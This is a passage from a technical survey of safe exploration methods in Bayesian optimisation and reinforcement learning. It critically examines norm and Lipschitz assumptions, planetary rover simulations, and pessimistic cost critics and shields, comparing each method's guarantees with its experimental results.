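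In the tests, LoSBO used a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function and increased by 10%. No user could do this, because the true function is unknown in practice. The tests therefore show that LoSBO works well when its assumption holds, but not how often users would get the constant right. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that an unknown function's Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as its norm. But a limit on how fast a temperature or a distance can change at least has a physical meaning, so an engineer can judge whether a proposed value is plausible.

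LoSBO also makes a stricter assumption about noise than SafeOpt does. It requires the noise to stay within a bound E, so its guarantee does not cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. When E is large, LoSBO can certify few inputs as safe from each measurement.

### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements alone cannot bound the norm from above, so any method that estimates an upper bound from data needs a further assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions with known norms that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. It assumes that the average norm of such functions is at least as large as the true norm. It then sets B to at least the average norm in its sample plus a margin for sampling error.

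The estimate improves with more data because additional measurements constrain the random functions more tightly. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest B that PACSBO would accept fell from 5.71 after five measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. If the random functions are too smooth, however, their average norm can be below the true one. The guarantee also covers only the norm estimate, and the paper leaves a proof of safety to future work. PACSBO caused no failures in 15 trials on a real pendulum that a motor has to keep upright.

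The 2025 method provides the missing proof, assuming that the true norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. If it generates 1,000 functions, it can ignore nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next largest as B. With 99% confidence in the sample, this B is at least as large as the true norm with probability 90%. With δ at 1%, the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when the norm is known.

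In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice. But these functions closely resembled the ones the method generates, so the test provides little evidence about how it performs on functions that arise in other ways. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is one fixed function and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They have in effect replaced a guess about the norm with a guess about which functions are typical, which has the advantage of allowing data to correct B.

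They also tested the method on simulated robots and vehicles. Each option added a constant correction to the actions of a policy trained in simulation, and each round was a full run in a slightly changed environment, such as one with added wind. The method improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt often violated the limit when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when the norm was large. Although the tasks were sequential, the learner treated each run as one bandit round, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with their drone.

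### Allowing a set rate of violations

In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the user choose a permitted share of unsafe rounds, α, instead of promising that every round is safe. They guarantee that the learner stays within this share for any function. The user needs no norm, Lipschitz constant or correct kernel, but the learner must find out after each round whether its choice was safe.

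The algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a score that rises after a violation and falls after a safe round, and this score sets the width of the intervals. At a score of 0.9, for example, the learner uses intervals that would be 90% reliable if the Gaussian process were correct. At a score of 1 or more, the intervals become infinitely wide and the learner may choose only from its safe seed.

Suppose a run has 50 rounds, α is 0.3 and the score starts at 0. With the settings from one of the experiments, a violation adds about 1.45 to the score and a safe round subtracts about 0.55. After a first violation the score is 1.45, so the learner returns to the seed. A safe round then lowers the score to 0.90, which gives intervals of about 1.6 standard deviations. A second safe round lowers it to 0.35, which gives intervals of 0.45 standard deviations. A third lowers it below zero, and the learner then uses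 the model's estimate with no margin. This rule limits violations to at most 15 in 50 rounds.

The proof for this version requires exact readings of safety. With noisy readings, Zhang and colleagues count a round as unsafe unless the reading is above the limit by some margin. The rate of unsafe rounds then stays within the permitted rate with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the user knows how likely large errors are or can estimate this from samples of the noise.

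In a 20-round test with the permitted violation rate α set to 10%, SafeOpt exceeded that rate when its norm bound was too low or its length scale was three times too long, while SAFE-BOCP never did. When SafeOpt's assumptions were correct, it had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible value, compared with 84.5% for SAFE-BOCP, so permitting violations brought little benefit. SAFE-BOCP suits film recommendation, one of the applications that Zhang and colleagues tested, because a bad recommendation does little harm. If a violation means crashing a drone, a 10% rate is acceptable only when the drone can be replaced.

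### Information gain and dimension

Even with a correct norm bound, a learner with many parameters needs far more data to explore. One reason is that the width of the intervals in SafeOpt's theorem depends partly on the information gain γ, the most that T observations could reveal about f. The table gives standard upper bounds on γ in d dimensions, omitting constants and, for the Matérn kernel, logarithmic factors. The Matérn-3/2 kernel allows rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel.

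| Kernel | Growth of γ | d = 1, T = 1 million | d = 10, T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log T | 14 | 138 |
| Squared exponential | (log T)^(d+1) | 191 | 3.5 trillion |
| Matérn-3/2 | T^(d/(d+3)) | 32 | 41,000 |

The figure of 3.5 trillion is not a realistic estimate, because the information in T observations grows at most in proportion to T. In ten dimensions, the value given by the formula for the squared exponential kernel falls below T only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ observations.

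SafeOpt's theorem requires enough rounds T for T/γ² to reach a level proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel, T/γ² grows as √T in one dimension, so halving ε takes 16 times as many rounds. In two dimensions it grows only as T^(1/5), so halving ε takes about 1,000 times as many. In three or more dimensions, the bound on γ behind these rates no longer shows that T/γ² grows. If the set of options is finite, the learner is still guaranteed to finish eventually, but the guaranteed number of rounds then grows at least with the square of the number of options.

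A large number of options is also a problem for SafeOpt, because it checks every point on a grid. A grid with ten points along each of ten dimensions has 10¹⁰ points, and storing both ends of the confidence interval at each one would take about 160 gigabytes. Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical above about three dimensions.

A coarser grid uses less memory but may leave the next point too far away to certify as safe. If each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, a million grid points are 0.001 apart in two dimensions but about 0.18 apart in eight. This explains why SafeOpt hardly explored in Tokmak and colleagues' simulated tasks with six and eight parameters, even when its assumed norm was small.

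Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for MDPs with a mentor uses no Gaussian process or grid, but it faces the same difficulty. For n-dimensional states, its 2025 regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). If the bound is tight, halving the average regret takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, ignoring logarithms, which is 16 times as many for one dimension and about 4 million times as many for ten. The bound on the number of questions has the same exponent, so in a run of a million steps with ten dimensions, the learner could ask the mentor roughly 530,000 questions.

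They trace the exponent to the number of questions needed to cover the state space, and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce it considerably. Irreversibility is not the cause. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable.

### Searching fewer dimensions at a time

Several methods avoid a grid over the whole space. Fiedler and colleagues mention one by Kirschner and colleagues, who used it to tune a particle accelerator. It searches along one-dimensional subspaces. A line with a spacing of 0.1 has only about ten cells, however many parameters the machine has. A norm bound for the whole function also holds along any line through it, so SafeOpt's safety proof still applies. But the learner may get stuck if an unsafe stretch blocks the line and the way around it runs in another direction.

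Tokmak and colleagues instead place small cubes around the options already tried and give each cube its own grid and norm estimate. The norm inside a cube is never larger than the norm over the whole space, and it may be much smaller if f is irregular only in unsafe regions. With these cubes, their method improved the reward in the tasks with six and eight parameters.

One version of LoSBO needs no grid. Its safe set is a collection of balls around the options already tried, and it looks for the next option inside each ball with an ordinary local search. Fiedler and colleagues ran it on test functions with up to ten parameters. This solves the computational problem but not the shortage of data. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills less than a billionth of a cube with sides of length 1, so each measurement certifies only a tiny fraction of the space as safe. All these methods work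 best when a good option lies close to the seed.

### Why an MDP makes both problems worse

The unknown function in a bandit problem maps an option to a number, whereas in an MDP with unknown dynamics it maps a state and an action to a new state. The usual model of a quadrotor has twelve state variables (position, speed, orientation and rotation) and four control inputs. A learner that starts without a physical model must therefore bound the norms of twelve unknown functions, each of sixteen variables. A grid that divides the range of each variable into ten intervals would have 10¹⁶ cells.

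A cautious norm bound slows or stops exploration in a bandit problem. In SBSRL it also multiplies the number of sampled models that the learner has to check.

Restricted movement also affects the repairs. PACSBO's estimate of the norm became accurate when measurements covered the whole range densely. An MDP learner collects data only along the paths it takes, and it may pass through a given combination of position and speed only for an instant. To take sixteen measurements there, it must reach that state sixteen times. SAFE-BOCP depends even more on the learner being free to choose where it goes, because its guarantee requires a return to the seed as soon as the allowance of violations is used up. A rover at the bottom of a crater cannot do that, and if the harm appears only hours later, the score rises too late.

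The Lipschitz approach carries over best when moves are deterministic. CoLSafe-MDP certifies states without a norm bound, and the method of Bıyık and colleagues uses Lipschitz constants even when the moves are unknown. Both need constants that are known in advance, and the method of Bıyık and colleagues also scales exponentially with dimension.

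## Terrain simulations with and without a way back

Simulations can test whether an algorithm still stays safe in practice when the smoothness settings are wrong and the theorems no longer apply. They can also show what each part of an algorithm contributes, if researchers remove one part at a time and run the rest on the same map. Turchetta and colleagues made this kind of comparison with SafeMDP on a map of Mars. SafeMDP adds two conditions on movement to SafeOpt's certification rule, so their experiment directly tests what an MDP adds to a bandit problem.

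### Removing one part of SafeMDP at a time

The map comes from satellite data with a resolution of one metre and covers 120 by 70 metres, or 8,400 cells. The rover can try to move from each cell to any of its four neighbours. A climb steeper than 30° fails and may damage the rover, so the safety threshold allows climbs of at most 25°, or 47 cm per cell. Any descent counts as safe. The rover starts on fairly level ground. One corner of the map has a hill the rover cannot climb, and another has a crater it can enter but not leave.

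Each variant ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No return test | Soon reached a cell with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
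| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The variant without the return test is the closest to a bandit learner. It still had SafeOpt's safety limit, and its difficulty was a lack of safe moves rather than a dangerous climb. Running out of safe moves cannot happen in a bandit problem.

The variant without the safety limit kept the return test, but the test excluded nothing. The rover's movement model treats Mars as flat, and only the safety limit rules out climbs that are too steep. Without that limit, every cell seems to have a way back, even those in the crater. The return test is therefore useful only when combined with what the learner knows about safety.

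Expanders are part of SafeOpt, so removing them tests a component that the bandit and MDP methods share. Without them, the learner measured whichever safe move it was most uncertain about, even if the result could not enlarge the certified set.

These results come from one map and one starting area. They show how each variant can fail, but not how often it would.

### The interval width in the theorem and in the experiment

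SafeMDP's theorem uses the same interval width as SafeOpt's, with a half-width of √β standard deviations and β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). With δ at 5%, the theorem would require about 90 standard deviations in the first round and nearly 490 in round 525, even if γ were only 1 and B were zero. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which by their formula gives about 1.4 standard deviations. This is even less than the two to four that Fiedler and colleagues found in implementations of SafeOpt.

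A move on level ground is 47 cm within the limit. With the experiment's intervals, the learner can certify such a move once the standard deviation of the estimated height difference is below 33 cm. With the theorem's intervals in round 525, the standard deviation would have to be below 1 mm. Each height measurement has noise of 7.5 cm, so the learner would need thousands of measurements to certify a single move and would hardly get beyond its seed.

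Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed width is meant to provide safety in each round rather than over the whole run. If the model is correct, a move that only just passes the test has about an 8% chance of being too steep, so a few dozen such moves would very probably include a violation. The rover did much better, presumably because most of the moves it certified were well below the 25° threshold. The gap between that threshold and the rover's 30° limit also gave it some protection, since a 28° climb exceeds the threshold without harming the rover.

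The experiment also departed from the theorem by certifying moves directly from their confidence intervals and using the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The result is therefore evidence that narrow intervals can be safe on this terrain, but the experiment did not test the theorem's joint guarantee.

### When a safety constraint increases exploration

A safety limit reduces the number of options a learner can explore in a bandit problem, but it can increase how much the learner explores in an MDP, because a learner that gets stuck learns almost nothing more. Moldovan and Abbeel found this increase in simulations that define safety as the ability to return home.

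Their first tests used random grids in which each cell had a height from 1 to 5. The learner could descend any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring cells. Some cells were walls. They ran 1,000 tests on grids of 10 × 10 cells, 500 on 20 × 20, 100 on 30 × 30 and 20 on 40 × 40. Adding the safety constraint increased the share of the grid the learner uncovered. Standard exploration methods did poorly because they rely on every mistake being reversible.

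Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 cells of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5° and descend slopes of up to 45°. Its model treated the heights of different cells as independent, so, unlike SafeMDP, it could not infer one height from another. Instead, it measured distant heights using a simulated sensor with an error of about 2 cm at 20 metres.

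The table shows how much the rover learned in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy of its height estimates. The first column gives the permitted probability that the rover cannot return.

| Permitted failure probability | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 10% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 30% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

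Even under the strictest constraint in the table, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did with no constraint, because the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that judged safety from the average of all possible MDPs did as badly as the unconstrained one, even with a permitted failure probability of 2%. This confirms, on real terrain, the paper's objection to averaging.

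Among the constrained rovers, those allowed more risk learned more. But few designers would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover. The permitted probability could not be set to zero on this map. Planning would not slow a real rover much, since the rover needs about 16.6 minutes to cross one cell at top speed.

### Both methods on the same maps

Turchetta and colleagues did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although both groups simulated the same rover on the same part of Mars. Two of the paper's conference reviewers criticised this omission. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) compared both methods with a new one, SafeExpOpt-MDP, which explores uncertain ground only if it might lead to more reward.

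The table gives the total reward on three maps. The first row is an average over 100 random grids, scaled so that a learner that knows everything in advance scores 1. On the Mars maps, the rover earns reward only inside a region of scientific interest.

| Map | SafeExpOpt-MDP | Moldovan and Abbeel | SafeMDP | Safety known in advance | Safety and reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30 × 30 cells | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |
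| Mars, 40 by 30 m | 36 | 29 | 5 | 48 | 63 |
| Holden Crater on Mars, 70 × 70 cells | 67 | 45 | 0 | 78 | 458 |

SafeMDP explored the largest share of every map and earned the least reward, as expected of an algorithm that ignores it. On the random grids, the differences between the three methods were small compared with the variation between runs.

The last two columns show how much was lost by not knowing what is safe and how much by not knowing where the reward is. At Holden Crater, knowing the safe cells in advance would have raised the total only from 67 to 78, and knowing the rewards as well would have raised it to 458. Most of the loss there came from uncertainty about reward, which bandit learners also face.

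### Moving shadows on the Moon

A return route can also disappear while the learner is away. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) tested this by removing parts of its learner's model of time. The learner was a simulated solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 10 metres wide. A cell was safe if it was bright enough. The simulation covered about 15 days in 200 steps.

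The full method took no unsafe actions, while a learner that treated brightness as constant took 17. Another learner modeled separate effects of place and time but no interaction between them, so it could not represent a shadow moving across the ground. It took 14 unsafe actions. On 100 random grids of 20 × 20 cells, the learner without the interaction failed 25 times and the full method never failed. Zero failures in 100 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

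The full method was also so cautious that it identified only 24% of the safe lunar states, although every state it classified as safe was safe. The lunar map favoured methods that assume gradual change, because Wachi and colleagues had only five images of the area and interpolated linearly between them. A cell on their map darkens steadily over days, whereas the edge of a real shadow may cross it much faster.

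### A cheaper estimator on the same terrain

In 2026, Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with a version of SNO-MDP that uses a Gaussian process and stops expanding its certified set early. Their Mars map had 40 × 40 cells, and about a sixth of them were steeper than the 29° limit.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
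| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Time for the exploration phase | 0.8 s | 10.7 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35 s | 76 s |

CoLSafe-MDP thus certified nearly three times as many states, but this comparison has two problems. First, the 40 × 40 grid has only 1,600 states, of which about 1,330 are safe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe cells, and Murali and colleagues do not explain the figure. Second, the early-stopping rule is meant to leave states uncertified when exploring them seems unlikely to be useful, so the baseline's smaller certified set is partly intended. CoLSafe-MDP's higher reward is better evidence that the baseline stopped too soon on this map.

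The difference in speed is easier to interpret. It matches the results on a random grid, where CoLSafe-MDP's computing time hardly rose between 50 and 300 iterations, while the baseline's rose steeply.

The single violation on Mars is weak evidence of how often either algorithm fails, because Murali and colleagues do not report how many runs they made. Even if every run is safe, it takes 59 independent runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the δ they used.

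CoLSafe-MDP's guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant, which Murali and colleagues set to 0.08 for the Mars terrain, the same value they used for the random grid. If distance is measured in cells, this value assumes that the ground takes at least seven cells to change from level to a 29° slope. They do not report whether the terrain meets this condition.

### Tuned settings and certain moves

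Researchers chose the smoothness settings in these simulations by looking at the results they gave. Turchetta and colleagues say that they had to tune theirs to get both safety and satisfactory exploration on a one-metre grid. They used a length scale of 14.5 metres, and cautious settings would have made it too hard to certify the next cell as safe. Wachi and colleagues found their settings for the random grids by trial and error, and Murali and colleagues could reproduce SNO-MDP's results only with settings different from the published ones. A researcher can discard a setting that sends a simulated rover into a crater and try another, but on Mars the first such setting could end the mission. One reviewer of SafeMDP asked how sensitive its safety was to these settings, but the published paper reports no test of this.

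The maps in both 2018 papers also leave out some of the most important hazards, rocks and cliffs, where safety changes abruptly from one spot to the next. The evidence from Mars is less varied than the number of papers suggests, because all the Martian maps described here, except the one of Holden Crater, come from the same area, at about 31° south and 202° east.

The states are also few and simple. The largest map has 10,000 cells, and a state is only a position, without speed, heading or wheel wear. The learner can measure the safety value directly. Unsafe moves cause harm immediately, so none of these simulations tests delayed harm.

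Above all, the moves are never random, so the same move from the same cell always has the same result, although in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulations the learner may not know that result until it has measured the heights accurately. This leaves out slipping. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) and Turchetta and colleagues (2016) cite the same engineering guide to the rover, but the 2012 paper limits climbs to 5° because the rover may slip on anything steeper, while the 2016 paper treats 30° as the maximum. On a slope between these limits, a real rover might climb or slide back, so SafeMDP's certified route home would no longer be certain.

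*Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar* (2023) considers this kind of uncertainty for a solar-powered rover whose faults occur at random, at a known average rate per distance driven. The number of faults on a drive follows a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit. If the average is one fault per drive, about 2% of drives have four or more. No fixed safety threshold can hold with certainty, so the goal is to find the recovery policy most likely to bring the rover to a safe region.

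## Pessimistic cost estimates from neural networks

In the terrain simulations, a state was only a position on a grid. A simulated car in a widely used set of test tasks has 24 sensor readings, far too many for a grid. Deep reinforcement learning handles such problems with neural networks, which can generalise to states not in their training data. The usual safety tool in deep reinforcement learning is a cost critic, a network that predicts the future cost Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s.

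The learner can use a cost critic much as SafeOpt uses its confidence bounds. It adds a margin to the predicted cost and prefers actions whose raised prediction fits the budget. SafeOpt's proof relies on the true value never being worse than the pessimistic estimate, which follows from the kernel, the norm bound and the noise level. The neural networks below have no comparable guarantee. If the raised prediction is still too low, the learner may approve a dangerous action, and the rest of the proof no longer applies.

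### How small errors build up

A bandit learner measures the quantity it wants to limit. A critic has to predict a total that may take 1,000 steps to arrive, and it usually learns without waiting for it. After a step from s to s′ with cost c, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

c + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the policy's next action and γ is the discount factor. The target contains the critic's own prediction, so errors can feed on themselves. Suppose every target is too low by a constant e. The critic's error E then settles where E = e + γE, which gives

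E = e / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the error approaches 100e as updates continue, reaching about 10e after ten rounds, 63e after a hundred and 99e after five hundred. An error of 0.1 per step grows to 10, in tasks where the budget is often 25. If a bandit learner's measurements are all 0.1 too low, its estimate is only 0.1 too low.

### Adding a margin

One way to make a critic pessimistic is to train it to overestimate. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did this for a learner whose only safety feedback is a signal that it has failed, which ends the episode. Its critic predicts the probability of failure. Training minimises

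The network's cost estimate, Q, is trained to minimize ½ · (average squared gap between Q and its target) − α · (average Q for the policy's actions − average Q for the actions in the data).

The second part raises predictions for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions in the data. If the policy would take exactly the actions in the data, the average prediction is the same for both sets of actions, so this part adds no pessimism overall.

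Before each step, the learner samples an action from its policy and takes it if the predicted failure probability is below a threshold. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted probability of failure.

Another way is to train an ensemble of M critics that start from different random weights, often with different random subsets of the data. The pessimistic estimate is then either the largest prediction or the mean plus k standard deviations:

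Q⁺(s, a) = max Qᵢ(s, a), or Q⁺(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + k · σ(s, a).

Here σ measures only how much the critics disagree. With five critics, no prediction can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so setting k = 2 is always at least as cautious as taking the maximum.

Disagreement can also be added to the cost c as a penalty, so that training uses c + λ · σ. Wendl and colleagues use a penalty of this form, and their theorem assumes that σ is calibrated. Practitioners who replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks use the networks' disagreement about the next state as σ, but nothing guarantees that this disagreement is calibrated.

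Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, penalise disagreement between five cost critics. They start from a reference level k standard deviations above the mean and use a formula from option pricing for the average amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds it:

σ · [φ(k) − k · (1 − Φ(k))],

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. With their k of about 1.8, the bracket equals 0.0145. They multiply the result by 0.15, so the penalty is 0.0022σ, about 800 times smaller than a margin of 1.8σ. As they point out, the formula only sets the size of an ordinary disagreement penalty. They describe that penalty as neither the probability of a rare high cost nor a guaranteed error bound.

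### What disagreement misses

Hou and colleagues' five critics learn from the same targets, so if a target is 10 too low, all five may learn the same wrong value, and a penalty for disagreement won't correct it. Their estimates also agree once they have learned a hazard well. All five may predict the correct average cost of crossing a slippery slope, and the penalty then gives no extra protection against a rare bad run.

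Disagreement between critics responds to missing data, but its size did not generally track the prediction error. For 15 fixed policies, Hou and colleagues removed a region of the training data, retrained the critics and checked whether disagreement could identify the missing region. Their score is the probability that disagreement is higher at a random point inside the region than at one outside, so guessing gives 0.5. They report two gains in this score, 0.168 and 0.099, over critics that had lost the same amount of data in other ways.

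Their main experiment provides less evidence about the effect of disagreement than its results might suggest. Over 175 training runs on five tasks, none of six other methods had both a higher average reward and a lower average cost in the worst episodes. But the disagreement penalty acts only while the learner is also penalising average cost. In the Ant task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot, that happened in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so disagreement can hardly explain the result there. Removing the penalty also had mixed effects. The full method earned more reward in one task, had less severe bad episodes in another and did better on both in a third.

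### Choosing the actions that look cheapest

A learner that takes the action with the lowest predicted cost can underestimate that cost, even when the critic is right on average. Suppose ten actions have the same true future cost and the critic's errors are independent and standard normal. Each error averages zero, but the smallest of the ten averages about −1.54, so the learner underestimates the cost of its chosen action by about 1.54 on average.

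This shortfall then enters the targets for earlier states. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, taking the lowest of ten estimates makes each target about 0.15 too low. If the errors recur at every update, the critic's total error can grow to about 15 with γ = 0.99. SafeOpt also chooses among uncertain estimates, but with high probability its confidence bounds hold for every option at once, including the one it picks.

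In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this underestimation in two standard methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits the estimated cost at each policy update, and PID Lagrangian penalises cost with a weight that rises and falls with constraint violations. During training on simulated navigation and running tasks, Gao and colleagues ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the actual discounted costs and subtracted that average from the critic's prediction.

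Both methods' critics consistently underestimated costs. The paper calls the gap significant but shows its size only in graphs. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 3% of the spread between episodes. Checking a critic this way just once can take a million steps, compared with ten million for all of training, so it is practical only in simulation.

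Their correction, called MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states from recent runs and adds an extra cost near them. Before rescaling, this cost is

√(Σ 0.001 / (dᵢ² + 0.001)),

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th of the ten nearest unsafe states in memory. If all ten are at distance 0, the extra cost is about 3.2. At distance 0.1 it is 0.95, and at distance 1 it is 0.1. The algorithm raises the weight on this cost when the critic has been too low and reduces it when the critic has been too high, which it judges by comparing predictions with costs in sampled runs.

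With MICE, the critic's average error approached zero and violations fell, while reward was similar to or better than with the other methods. Adding a constant to the cost estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Adding the same constant to every estimate does not change which action has the lowest estimated cost, so it cannot direct the learner away from particular dangers.

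Gao and colleagues also tried using the larger of two critics' predictions. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, and they attribute the remainder to correlated errors. In the ten-action example, taking the larger of two predictions for each action and then the lowest of the ten results would still give an average error of about −0.67, even if the critics' errors were independent. With four critics, the average error would be about zero if their errors were independent, but −1.54 if their errors were identical.

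Gao and colleagues prove that MICE's estimates converge to the correct values, but only when there are finitely many states, each state-action pair has its own table entry, and every pair is visited infinitely often. The theorem therefore does not cover the neural networks in the experiments. The proof also requires the extra cost to be multiplied by γⁿ after n updates, so with γ = 0.99, less than 1% of it is left after 460 updates. The theorem does not establish whether the estimates are high enough early in training.

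### The failure bound for Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do claim a bound on failures during training. With probability at least 1 − ω, the failure probability of the policy after an update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + γ · m · √(2κ)/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted failure probability per episode, and ζ is the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates an action's extra risk, and κ limits how much an update may change the policy. Finally, m is the largest extra risk in any state from following the new policy for one step. Because m depends on the new policy, the proof bounds it by 2.

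The experiments used γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01. With m = 2, the last term is about 2,800, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by at least 28 to cancel that term, but the method caps its predictions at 1. With an overestimate of 1, κ would have to be about 800 times smaller. The true m may be far below 2, but without any overestimation it would have to be below 0.0007 for the bound to be informative. The same term appears in Gao and colleagues' bound on the expected cost after an update. With their settings, it equals 1,400m, or 140 if m is 0.1, which exceeds the budget of 25.

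The proof also requires the pessimism weight α to be large enough to produce the necessary overestimate. The required α grows as the new policy becomes more like the previous one, because the two averages in the training formula then nearly cancel. If the policy is unchanged in even one of the states considered, no finite α is enough. Small updates therefore help with the last term of the bound but make the condition on α harder to satisfy. In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues set α to 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5.

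A further assumption is that every action the learner carries out has passed the threshold test. The threshold is

(1 − γ) · (χ − failure rate in the previous round of training).

With χ at 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, this threshold is 0.0002. A completely safe action fails the test if the critic overestimates its risk by more than that. If the previous failure rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative and no predicted probability can pass. The learner then takes the action with the lowest of 100 predictions, a fallback the theorem does not cover. If the errors were independent and normal, that prediction would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. The theorem needs the critic to overestimate risk, but overestimation makes the learner rely more on the fallback, which favours actions whose risk is underestimated.

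Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this fallback breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Even with χ set to zero, their learner failed quite a few times. Its average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. They report that the guarantee held for most of training, but this describes the measured failure rate, since these settings could not have met the theorem's conditions.

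### Measuring the errors of a shield

A theorem about a learned critic can be more useful if it includes the critic's errors explicitly. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) proves such a theorem for a policy whose network is fixed after training. The policy adapts to a new task by taking the record of earlier episodes as input. A shield gives each action a margin of B − Q⁺, where B is the remaining budget and Q⁺ is the largest prediction from an ensemble of cost critics.

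The shield makes actions with a negative margin less likely but does not forbid them. If an action is predicted to exceed the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies its weight by e⁻ˣ. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and three equally weighted actions have predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6. The learner chooses them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, so it has a 29% chance of taking an action that the critic predicts will exceed the budget.

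The theorem says how much of the margin can disappear in one step:

next margin ≥ current margin − critic's inconsistency − L · (error in the predicted next state).

The next margin is the margin of the best action available at the next step, and L limits how quickly the critic's predictions change between states. The critic is inconsistent if the cost just incurred plus its new prediction is more than its old prediction. For example, if it predicted a total cost of 5, the step cost 1, and it now predicts another 4.5, the inconsistency is 0.5. An average inconsistency of 0.05 per step would use up 5 units of budget over 100 steps.

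This inequality holds however bad the critic is, because the bound includes the critic's errors. But the learner can calculate the inconsistency only after taking the step, and the theorem does not limit it in advance, whereas SafeOpt's confidence intervals provide a limit of that kind before the learner acts. Kwon and colleagues state that their result does not certify the safety of the shielded policy as a whole.

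Kwon and colleagues report diagnostics for the terms of the bound, including the error in predicted next states, which was largest for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On that task, the shielded policy had 81% lower average cost than the same kind of policy without a shield, but also 39% lower reward. They suggest that the prediction error made the shield too cautious. If so, an inaccurate critic can reduce reward as well as safety.

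In two navigation tasks, the shield initially led to higher costs than the unshielded policy. Its costs fell below the unshielded policy's in the second episode for a simulated car and in the third for a simpler robot. The shield therefore gave the least protection when it had the least data about the task, whereas SafeOpt is usually most cautious at that stage.

In the running tasks, both reward and cost rose when the shield considered more candidate actions, even though a larger set should make it easier to find a low-cost action. One possible explanation is that a larger set is more likely to contain an action whose cost the critic badly underestimates.

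### Correcting a critic with real outcomes

Recalibration adjusts a critic's predictions after comparing them with actual costs. Conformal prediction, which Ma and colleagues used to certify policies, does this in a way that gives a guarantee for a fixed policy. Suppose a designer runs the policy 99 times, records how far each run's actual cost exceeded the critic's initial prediction, and sorts these excesses. If the 90th smallest is 4, the designer adds 4 to every later prediction. The actual cost of a new run will then be no higher than the raised prediction with probability at least 90%, even if all the critics share the same error.

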